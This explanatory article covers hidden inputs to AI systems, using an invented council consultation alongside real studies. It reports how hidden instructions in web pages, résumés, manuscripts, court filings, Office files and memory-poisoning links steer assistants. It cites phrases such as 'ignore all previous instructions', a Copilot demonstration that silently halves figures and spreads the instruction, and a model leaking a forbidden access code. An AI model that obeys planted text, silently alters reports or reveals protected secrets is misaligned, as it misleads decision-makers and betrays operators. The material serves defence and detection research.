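# Checking the inputs to an AI system before acting on its answer: hidden instructions, outdated data and missing perspectives

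## What an AI system reads before it answers

A large language model is a program that has been trained on a very large amount of text and continues a passage by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot run on such models. When someone asks an assistant a question, the model also receives standing instructions from the company behind the product. The user may attach documents, and the software may add results from a search of the web or a database. The answer depends on all of this material. If part of it is wrong or someone has tampered with it, the model can reason well and quote accurately and still mislead the reader.

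Before anyone acts on an AI system's answer, an input-side check examines the material the system read. It looks for three faults: text planted to steer the model, data that was correct when recorded but is now out of date, and evidence that leaves out some of the affected people or viewpoints. Only planted text requires bad intent, while outdated and one-sided material usually results from ordinary office lapses, such as a file that nobody replaced or a survey that some people never saw.

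In an invented example that will recur, a council is considering a cut to a bus route. An officer gives an AI assistant 4,000 consultation responses, a ridership report and the local transport plan, and asks for a summary for councillors to read before they vote. One response, a PDF, contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to give most space to residents who could manage without the route. The ridership report uses passenger counts from before a health centre opened beside one of the stops. The council ran the consultation only online, so passengers who do not use the internet are barely represented. Even if every sentence of the summary accurately reflected the files, it could still be a poor basis for the vote.

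### The kinds of input

Engineers call the material that a model receives for one answer its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists system instructions, tools, external data and the conversation history as parts of the context. Anything else the model can draw on comes from its training data, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has the user's full situation. If neither the files nor the training data mention the new health centre, the assistant cannot take it into account.

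The table lists the main inputs from the point of view of a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as the council does.

| Input | What it is | Who can alter it | Can the deployer inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and images from which the developer made the model | The developer, and earlier anyone whose writing the developer collected | Rarely; at best the developer publishes a summary |
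| Operator instructions | Text that the builder of the product places ahead of every conversation | The builder of the product | Yes, if the deployer wrote them; otherwise only if the vendor discloses them |
| Uploaded files | Documents and images that the user attaches | The author, and anyone who edited the file on its way | Yes, although the page on screen may not show all the text that software extracts |
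| Retrieved passages | Passages that the system finds by searching a collection or the web | Anyone who can write to the collection; on the open web, anyone at all | Its own collection, yes; web pages only if the system keeps what it fetched |
| Tool results | Data that another program returns, such as a database or a second model | Whoever runs that program or can write to its records | Only if the system logs the results |
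| Stored memory | Notes that the system saved from earlier sessions | The user, the system, and indirectly the author of anything the system read while making the notes | Depends on the product |

Deployers know less about training data than about any other input. In *Developing Trustworthy AI*, an article for the professional association ISACA, Kazi (2024) observes that some enterprises do not know what data trained their models or where it came from. The US Army once proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would have named the training sources, but dropped it after industry criticism. Kazi illustrates the danger with two answers from Google's AI Overviews in 2024. One recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and the other recommended eating a rock a day, apparently based on a Reddit joke and an article in the satirical paper The Onion. She treats both as faults of training, but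 the jokes may have come from web pages, which a search product also reads when it answers a question. The difference matters because a deployer may be able to keep a web page out of the context but cannot remove a text from a finished model.

Operator instructions can shape an answer without being visible in it. In its document on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. Anthropic says the model should comply even though the airline gives no reason, because a new employee would assume there was one. A council that buys a finished assistant is in the same position as the airline's customer. The vendor may have told the assistant to keep summaries short or avoid controversy, and the council officer would see only the resulting summary, not the instruction.

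Many more people can write to the files, web pages and messages that an AI system reads. Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool results as places where an outsider's words can enter, and adds images, audio and video for models that accept them. A plain text file is enough. Email may be the most open of these, since anyone with the address can write to the mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports a 2026 campaign in which the same message carried a lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox.

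In retrieval, a system searches a collection or the web and adds the passages it finds to the context. Many systems search an index prepared beforehand. Others let the model look for files as it works, which is slower but, as Anthropic points out, avoids the problem of a stale index. With a prepared index, the council could replace its transport plan and still receive summaries of the old one until the index is updated.

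In long tasks, the model that writes the answer may never receive the original documents. Anthropic describes systems in which several models each read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. It also describes compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary, and warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that only later prove important. An assistant might well handle 4,000 consultation responses in this way. An officer who inspected only the final context would then see only summaries, and could not tell what they had left out or which response had distorted one of them.

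### No firm boundary between instructions and data

The white text in the council's PDF is an attempt at indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in outside content to change what a model does when it reads that content. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, and the programmer Simon Willison credits them with the term on his weblog. They showed that a stranger could attack a model from a distance, whereas researchers had until then mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to it. The team hid instructions on a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when a user opened the page with the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The paper also foresaw that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's stored memory and so outlast the session, and that a user might unknowingly introduce one by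 pasting text from an attacker's website into a question.

A model asked only to summarise a document may follow instructions contained in it. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He starts from an older attack that looks similar. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types part of a command into, say, the name field of a web form. The website pastes this text into its own command, and the database carries out the result. The remedy is to send the command and the name to the database separately (a parameterised query), so that the database never treats the name as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases handle commands and data differently.

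A language model does not separate instructions from data. The developer's instruction, the user's request and the text of an attached PDF arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruitment tool told to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The model is less likely to follow that instruction because it is inside a CV, but no mechanism rules it out. He doubts that developers will ever solve this problem as completely as they solved it for databases.

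Developers also try to separate instructions from information in other ways. Anthropic states that Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands. Other developers wrap outside text in markers, or warn the model about it in the operator instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers and warnings useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. These measures are either more text in the same sequence or habits learned in training, which can fail.

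In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) try to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of everything that the surrounding system labels as data, so the same word has a different embedding in each role. In tests on open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, the method reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of text tasks and from 45 to 36 per cent on another. A council could not apply it to a commercial assistant, because it requires changing the model and training it further.

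David C concludes that designers should assume the model can be fooled and restrict what it can do. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails should not also be able to make payments. This is sound advice for assistants that take actions, but it helps the council less, because the council's assistant can only write a summary, and the summary is what the white text would distort.

### Why checking the answer is not enough

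Most checks on AI answers examine the answer after the model has produced it. A common check measures groundedness, which is how well the sources support the answer. In the version reproduced in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a second language model receives the question, the answer and the cited background material, and scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 according to how accurately it reflects that material. The second model is not instructed to check whether the material is reliable. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes in its definition of groundedness that a response can be grounded but incorrect if the source is wrong.

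More detailed tests can also miss outdated sources. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tests answers about places against a written brief, and judges each claim by where it came from and whether it is correct. One brief records 79 restaurants, so a model that gives another number loses marks for misreading it. If a dozen of those restaurants had since closed, an answer of 79 would still count as correct, because claims taken from the brief are checked against the brief. The summary of the council's ridership report would also pass, because each passenger count would match the report, even though the report describes a route without a health centre.

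People who never responded are even harder for such a check to detect. *RankJudge* (2026) includes instructions for a fact-checking model to break an answer into single claims and mark each as grounded or not. The model is instructed to skip statements that something is absent, unless the reference text directly contradicts them, on the grounds that absence "is not verifiable at claim granularity". This is a sensible rule for a fact-checker, but it means the check cannot reveal the passengers missing from an online consultation, since they left no claim to test and the summary makes none about them.

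Checking an answer against its sources does not always reveal planted text. If the white line had told the assistant to report that every resident welcomed the cut, a comparison with the 4,000 responses would probably have exposed the falsehood, provided that the checking model did not obey the same line. An instruction about emphasis is safer for the attacker, because every sentence it produces can be true. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers to an algebra quiz. One version contained a sixth problem that software could extract but a reader of the page could not see. Both assistants solved it, and all their mathematics was correct. A teacher who marked only the algebra would have found nothing wrong, although a hidden line had changed the assignment. This small test does not show how often this happens, but it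 does show that a correct answer does not prove the input was free of hidden text.

Answers can be checked against material closer to the original source. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of assistants with stored memory, had its judge compare answers with the original conversations instead of with what the memory system had kept. It found that correctness and grounding in evidence are distinct properties. A judge of this kind can catch a stored note that distorts the conversation, but it doesn't check whether the conversation itself was accurate.

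Output checks are still necessary because some failures occur after the model has read its inputs. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a test in which the operator's instructions contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. A user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model noted the prohibition in its written reasoning, then included the access code in its answer. Inspecting the operator's instructions would have revealed no problem, and only a check of the answer could have caught the leak. Checking the answer is also the only way to catch figures that a model invents or misreads.

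Checking an AI system's input is possible only if somebody has kept it. David C advises organisations to consider logging the model's full input and output, along with its use of tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds the resources that the system accessed. For the council, this means storing the text that the software extracted from each response alongside the PDF, because the white line is invisible on the page but readable in the extracted text.

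## Hidden instructions found in real documents

The council's white text is invented, but people have planted similar text in web pages, research papers, court filings and business email. How common it is depends on who is writing and why. It is rare on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. It may be more than a thousand times as common in job applications. Search Engine Journal reports a study that found hidden injections in roughly 1 per cent of résumés. Applicants stand to gain from a favourable verdict and have good reason to expect that software will read their résumés. Residents who answer a consultation have a similar stake, but perhaps less reason to expect that software will read their answers.

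### What the web search found

The 1.2 billion addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made up about half of its October 2025 snapshot. The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, most of them variations on a few patterns such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and searched every page for them. Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks. Two reviewers sorted the matches and confirmed that 12,075 were instructions to a machine. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The team queried those two services for the phrases themselves, so only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate frequency.

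The wording is repetitive. The 15,387 instances fit 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 per cent of the total. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. The table groups the instances by aim. Some had more than one, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
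| Protect data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this text or these personal details |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply, so that the site can recognise an AI |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product, or treat this page as the authority on its subject |
| Extract secrets | 13 | Reveal the operator's instructions or confidential data |

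Much of this text is meant to obstruct or expose the programs that collect web pages, not to sway a decision. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81 per cent of it on their own sites. Reputation manipulation, the category closest to the council's problem, makes up about a tenth of the total and includes 48 attempts to promote a job candidate.

About 70 per cent of the instances were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. The rest were in ordinary page elements. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, it found 2,703 instances still present but hidden and 236 that a visitor could see, while nearly all the others had disappeared. The most common hiding method was to make the text close in colour to its background. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with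 the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum in web accessibility guidelines. Some pale grey text that most people could read would fail that test, so the count for this method is probably too high.

Planted text also tends to stay on a page. The team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66 per cent of the copies from a year earlier already contained the planted text.

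Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses new or disguised wording, most languages other than English, text inside images, and pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors. The method also affects one of their main findings, that 99 per cent of the instances tell the model outright to abandon its task, because a search built largely on phrases of that kind will mostly find such instructions. It might well have missed the council's white line, which asks only for a change of emphasis.

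The amount of malicious text seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google scanned successive versions of Common Crawl and found a 32 per cent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Malicious cases included instructions to manipulate search results, steal access keys and delete files. Google put pranks and helpful hints in a separate category. However, Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google's report gave no estimate of how common planted text is. The number of malicious cases could therefore still be very small, even after the rise.

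In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported finding a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at assistants that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Forcepoint rates an assistant that can only summarise as low-risk. That rating is fair if the danger is theft, but less so if councillors will vote based on the summary.

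### How often models obeyed the web pages

To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different instructions from their collection. They gave the pages containing them to 13 language models and asked for a summary. Each model received each page in four formats, which makes 5,200 trials:

- plain text, with all the page's code stripped out;
- the HTML code of the page;
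- the server's full response, including the headers;
- a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it.

The researchers then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

Across all 13 models, the instruction succeeded in 81 of the 5,200 trials. It succeeded in 3.9 per cent of trials with plain text, 1.1 per cent with HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2 per cent with the full response. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8 per cent (24 of 300 trials). Larger and commercial models followed the instruction in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of plain-text trials.

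The researchers attribute the effect of format to what each format preserves. HTML code often marks a passage as a comment or as text the browser should not display, which gives the model a clue that the passage is not part of the page proper. Stripping out the code removes that clue. Extracting the text from the council's PDF has a similar effect, because the white line then looks like any other.

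The rates are hard to compare for two reasons. HTML pages and full responses were often too long for the model, and 20 per cent of the HTML trials and 26 per cent of the full-response trials ended in an error, so part of the apparent resistance is a failure to answer. Stripping a page to plain text normally removes its headers and comments, so in some of the plain-text trials the instruction may never have reached the model, and the rate for instructions that did reach it could be higher.

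Commercial models pointed out the planted text in 25 per cent of their trials and small models in 5 per cent. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. A user who sees such a warning cannot assume the rest of the answer is unaffected.

### Messages to AI reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences now give the manuscripts to a chatbot. In July 2025 Nikkei's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden messages asking AI tools for a good review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 such papers. Some of the messages bluntly demanded praise, while others set out a whole evaluation framework.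 Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* describes a 186-word message, in tiny white type inside the space after a full stop, that told the model to present the paper's strengths as transformative and its weaknesses as minor and easy to fix. The magazine traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested it as protection against harsh reviews by AI.

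When the story broke, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST called the practice unacceptable and announced that one paper would be withdrawn. According to The Decoder, Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. On this view, the hidden text is a trap, or honeypot, that can affect only reviewers who hand the work to an AI, because those who read the paper themselves never see it.

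Lin replies that the messages indicate an intent to manipulate because they consistently served their authors' interests. He argues that a real trap might tell an AI not to review the paper, whereas these messages asked it for a favourable verdict. His argument seems right, and a glowing review would also make a poor trap because nobody can tell it from honest praise. Not every reviewer who uses AI is breaking a rule, either. Elsevier forbids it, but Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

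In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences hid instructions in papers to detect AI use in peer reviews. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the NeurIPS organisers hid text in the papers they sent out for review. The text told a model to use certain stock phrases, which the organisers could then look for in the reviews. It did not improve the paper's chances of acceptance. ICML used a similar method and, according to *IntraGuard* (2026), rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken its policy.

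The NeurIPS trap also affected people it was not meant for. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word files when he reviews them, and the conversion made some of the hidden text visible. He initially rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the message, but changed his mind when he found one in a second paper. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in the organisers' copy of her own paper. Hidden text alone does not show who put it there. If the council's officer found a line of white text in a resident's PDF, it would be unwise to accuse the resident before finding out who else had handled the file.

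Lin's first version of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* based its case on motive and called the practice a form of research misconduct. A later version calls it a questionable research practice whatever the authors intended and whether or not the message worked. Lin also notes there that authors could insert the text for the review and remove it before publication, which would make the true number of cases hard to establish. However, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that such messages had reached published papers. In one case, Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal article after its authors confirmed inserting concealed instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

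### Why one experiment found 8 per cent and another 98

The first tests of these messages gave mixed results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave the papers very high ratings even without hidden text, so the ratings could not be attributed to the hidden request for praise. The model also did not follow a request to leave out the negatives. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an informal test by the university news site Cursor, found that ChatGPT at first called the hidden text in a real preprint an integrity violation, but became far more enthusiastic about the paper after a slight change to the message's wording.

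*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes a later, much larger experiment at the University of Turin. Torrielli's team put white text into 100 real computer science papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web interfaces, as a reviewer would. Two of the team's five kinds of message steered the review towards praise or harsh criticism. The other three were meant for conference organisers: one made the model refuse to write a review, one sent the user to an outside website, and one inserted a watermark that used Cyrillic letters indistinguishable from Latin ones. In the preprint, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent.

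Torrielli and his colleagues published a larger version, with 42,000 outputs, in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, hidden instructions for praise, refusal and redirection to a website each succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. The watermark succeeded 94 per cent of the time on ChatGPT and 88 per cent on Gemini.

The figure for praise is the least informative of these, because a request for praise will appear to succeed almost every time if the chatbot praises most papers anyway, as GPT-4o did in *Publish to Perish*. Torrielli shows that the steered reviews were more positive than human reviews of the same papers, but reviews from an unsteered chatbot might have been too. Requests for harsh criticism were a harder test, and in the preprint they succeeded in only 53 per cent of cases on ChatGPT and 79 per cent on Gemini. Refusal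 and redirection are the strongest evidence that a chatbot followed the hidden instructions, since a chatbot asked to review a paper would not normally do either.

Even so, the distance from the web study is enormous. The two experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Torrielli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a web page | Review a research paper |
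| Wording | 100 instructions found on the web, many of them unrelated to the task | Five kinds of message, written for the task |
| Models | 13, mostly open models of various sizes | ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Format | Plain text, HTML, full response or snapshot | Paper with white text, uploaded as a file |
| Success | 3.9 per cent on plain text; 8 per cent for small models | Above 98 per cent for three of the five kinds |

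The choice of models cannot explain the gap, because Torrielli's high rates came from two commercial products, and commercial models were among the most resistant in the web study, with 5 successful attacks in 800 trials. Format probably explains only a little. A file upload most resembles the plain-text condition, and the commercial models followed at most 3.4 per cent of the instructions in that condition.

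The remaining explanation is the task and the wording, which are hard to separate. An order to produce random numbers stands out because it has nothing to do with a summary, whereas a request to stress a paper's strengths concerns what the user asked for. Torrielli's team also phrased its messages to look like internal notes or formal system directives that belonged in the file, and found that they worked better near the beginning. The change of wording in the Cursor test also supports this explanation, but it remains an inference because nobody has run both sets of instructions on the same models and task.

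The lower figure measures how well the hidden text now on the web works on a model summarising a page. The higher one measures how well hidden text works when it is written for a particular model and a particular judgement. Writing it took no special skill, since the team used ordinary sentences in white type. A resident who plants a line in a consultation response is closer to the second case, but the council's assistant reads 4,000 responses, and neither experiment mixed one planted document with thousands of honest ones. *IntraGuard* argues that hidden text tends to lose its force in long academic papers. Torrielli's results suggest that a single paper is not long enough to protect the reader, but they don't show whether thousands of documents would be.

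### Text aimed at courts

In July 2026, a man representing himself in the Connecticut case *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion with three-point white type scattered through it. According to Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, he used the text to ask any AI that read the filing to take his side and to treat a previous ruling against him as a mistake to be corrected. The court discovered the text by looking at the filings, which had more white space on paper than his earlier ones.

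According to Search Engine Journal, the court warned Matthew Elliott about concealed text on 31 July and called a hearing for 4 August. On the morning of the hearing, he hid more text in a new filing. Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned him two days later, and he lost the right to file electronically. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, so the hidden instruction could not have worked. The judge held that the attempt's failure "does not excuse its impropriety", because whatever a party says to influence a decision must be open to the other side.

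Elliott told reporters that he had been auditing whether the court used AI. This is the honeypot defence again, and the same objection applies. A harmless marker would have been enough for an audit, but he wrote text instructing the AI to agree with him.

Smith also describes a petition in Brazil in which lawyers told the court's AI system to contest their claims only superficially and leave their documents unchallenged. The system detected and blocked the command. Smith considers the opposing solicitor a more likely target than a judge, since solicitors routinely load the other side's documents into AI tools. He thinks the risk is greatest in documents written once a dispute is expected, because nobody writing earlier had a reason to include instructions for AI software.

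### Buttons and office files

Companies have tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory for commercial reasons, a practice Microsoft (2026) calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies. Many used a "Summarize with AI" button on a website, which opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request contains the summary prompt the user expects, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it can affect answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

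All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Freely available software makes such a button easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many users clicked or how many memories changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

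The technique also gets around a common defence. Developers train models to distrust commands inside documents and web pages, but this command arrives as part of the user's own message. An organisation that checks only the files its staff upload would miss it. To find the command, the organisation would have to check the assistant's stored memories, or search its email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember".

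The security company Barracuda disclosed the phishing messages that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026, but did not say how widespread they were. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the recipient's assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent action in its summary.

The most troubling case for an office that trusts its own files is a demonstration, with no reported use by attackers. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot falsify a report and then copy the instructions into it. The Hacker News describes the steps:

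1. A user asks Copilot to draft a report, and Copilot reads a document with white text in it, either because the user attached it or because Copilot's own search of the user's files selected it.
2. Word removes the colour and size of the type before it sends the text to the model, so the hidden lines look like the rest.
3. Copilot writes the report with every financial figure halved, and adds the instructions at the end in white eight-point type. It mentions neither change.
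4. A colleague later uses this report as a source for another draft. The original document is no longer present, but Copilot again halves the figures and copies the instructions.

The instructions spread only when someone starts a new draft or edit with an affected file among the sources. From the second step onwards, that file is an ordinary internal report with a colleague's name on it, and nothing in the new session identifies the outside document the instructions came from. If an officer had drafted the council's ridership report this way, checking only residents' submissions would miss the hidden instructions.

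Microsoft blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model. Måløy says a modified version worked on an even newer model the next day, and that such attacks still succeeded when he published, 144 days after his first report. He advises users to review attached documents before starting a draft, and to check files Copilot has written or edited before anyone reuses them.

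## Comparing what a person sees with what the machine extracts

A reader would overlook both the white line in the council's PDF and the tiny type in the Connecticut court filings, but software extracts them like any other text. A check can look for hidden text without knowing its wording. It compares the document as a person sees it on the page with the text that software extracts, and reports whatever appears only in the extracted text.

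What a person sees can differ from what the machine extracts because software produces the two versions separately. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that a PDF viewer draws the shape of each character from the font, while an extractor looks up which letter the character stands for. The PDF standard does not require the two results to agree. The separation is useful because it lets people search and copy text and makes documents more accessible to disabled readers.

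### PhantomLint, step by step

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes an open-source program that makes this comparison for PDFs and web pages. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks, such as paragraphs, and records where each block sits on the page.
2. It compares each block with ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review, and keeps only the blocks that contain something similar.
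3. It renders the part of the page that the block occupies as an image.
4. It reads the image by optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into characters.
5. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR text. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports a hidden instruction, meaning hidden text that tells the model what to do.

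The image covers as small an area as possible because a page, such as an article about prompt injection, may show a phrase in one place and hide it in another. If the program read the whole page at once, the visible copy would keep it from detecting the hidden one.

The comparison works however the author hid the text, whether in white type, in tiny type, beyond the edge of the page or underneath a picture. OCR can be too sensitive for this purpose. It read off-white letters on a white background that a person would miss, so Murray made the program blur faint areas before reading them.

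He tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents in three groups.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files, each with an instruction hidden by a known method | 26 | Found all 26 |
| Papers accepted by the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025 | 3,257 | Flagged 3, all false alarms |
| Real CVs, preprints, web pages and other files that address an AI | 119 | Found all 113 with hidden instructions and flagged none of the 6 with visible ones |

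PhantomLint wrongly flagged 3 of 3,257 papers, a false positive rate (the share of harmless items that a check flags) of about 0.092 per cent. OCR errors caused all three mistakes, two over non-English letters and one over very small print. The rate assumes that none of the papers contained a hidden instruction. The conference organisers had earlier found some in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them before the test or PhantomLint missed them.

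The perfect score on real documents is less impressive because Murray found most of them by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the program's list. The council's white line, a request about emphasis, may not resemble any of the ten phrases, in which case step 2 would discard the block before any comparison. An organisation could lengthen the list or skip step 2, but skipping it would mean more OCR and more false alarms. The program is already slow. On a 2021 laptop, it averaged 68 seconds for a conference paper and 44 seconds for the real documents, many of which were short CVs. At 44 seconds each, the council's 4,000 responses would take about two days.

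### What applicants hide in résumés

Filtering by phrase is a serious weakness because most of the hidden text researchers have found in résumés contains no instructions. The figure of about 1 per cent for job applications comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of the co-authors. The first set of 83,277 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019. The team's detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19 per cent of the first set and 0.91 per cent of the second.

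In 90.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the first set and 95.7 per cent in the second, the applicant had hidden only data. Hidden data contains no command but adds claims or keywords meant to sway the result. Lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants hid work experience, a professional certificate, or requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement. About 60 per cent of the cases with hidden instructions combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then to recommend hiring the applicant.

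Zhang and colleagues call both kinds prompt injection, so the 1 per cent figure is easy to misread. By their percentages, only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. That is roughly 90 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, not the thousand times you would get from the 1 per cent figure.

According to the study's abstract, the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but the data show a peak followed by a decline. In the employers' systems, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5 to 1.0 per cent, but the estimated number of such résumés still grew because people submitted more résumés overall. The team suggests that publicity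 about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but it tested neither explanation. Publicity about AI cannot explain the cases from 2019, when applicants were already hiding keywords to fool ordinary search software.

Rates differed little between groups of applicants. In the matching product, the rate was 1.26 per cent for people with a master's degree and 1.07 per cent for those with a bachelor's. Applicants in Asia and Europe had somewhat higher rates than those in North America. The technology industry had the most cases, but its rate was close to average. The team warns employers not to use these figures to prejudge applicants.

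The study did not test whether hidden text changed any hiring decision. Experiments with other documents show that hidden data can reach the answer. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 210 Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from extracts of financial reports. Each contained a false fact that extraction software could read but Microsoft Office did not display. Four commercial models returned the false fact in 48 to 76 per cent of trials, depending on the service. Liu and Ming found the same weakness in all seven services they tested with doctored PDFs. When they removed the doctored parts and repeated the test 1,260 times, no answer contained the planted claim.

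Training a model to ignore commands in documents does not protect against hidden text that only makes a claim. If a resident's response to the council contained a hidden sentence claiming that 400 neighbours supported the cut, the assistant would have no obvious reason to treat it differently from the visible sentences around it.

### Two detectors for hidden data

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do not depend on a list of phrases. The first applies four rules to each piece of text in the PDF:

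- **Font size:** the type is smaller than 4 points.
- **Colour distance:** the text colour is too close to the background colour. Each colour has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the distance is √((R₁−R₂)² + (G₁−G₂)² + (B₁−B₂)²). The rule flags text below 15.
- **Pixel variation:** the area that the text occupies looks almost uniform when rendered. The rule flags a standard deviation in brightness below 3.
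- **Ink density:** less than 1.5 per cent of the pixels in that area differ from the background.

On a white page, text with a value of 250 in all three colours is about 9 away from the background, so the colour rule flags it. Text with a value of 240 is 26 away and passes, although a reader could easily overlook such pale grey.

About 2 per cent of résumés break at least one rule. The first detector sends only the suspicious excerpts from these résumés to a language model, which classifies each as attempted manipulation or an accident. The second detector uses a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. This model receives images of every page and all the extracted text, searches for text that is not visible in the images, and assesses whether someone hid it on purpose. Both detectors used GPT-5.

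Precision is the share of flagged items that the check was right to flag. The table compares the two detectors on the 62,029 résumés from the matching product for which both gave a valid result.

| | Rules, then a language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés flagged | 793 | 602 |
| Estimated precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per file | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
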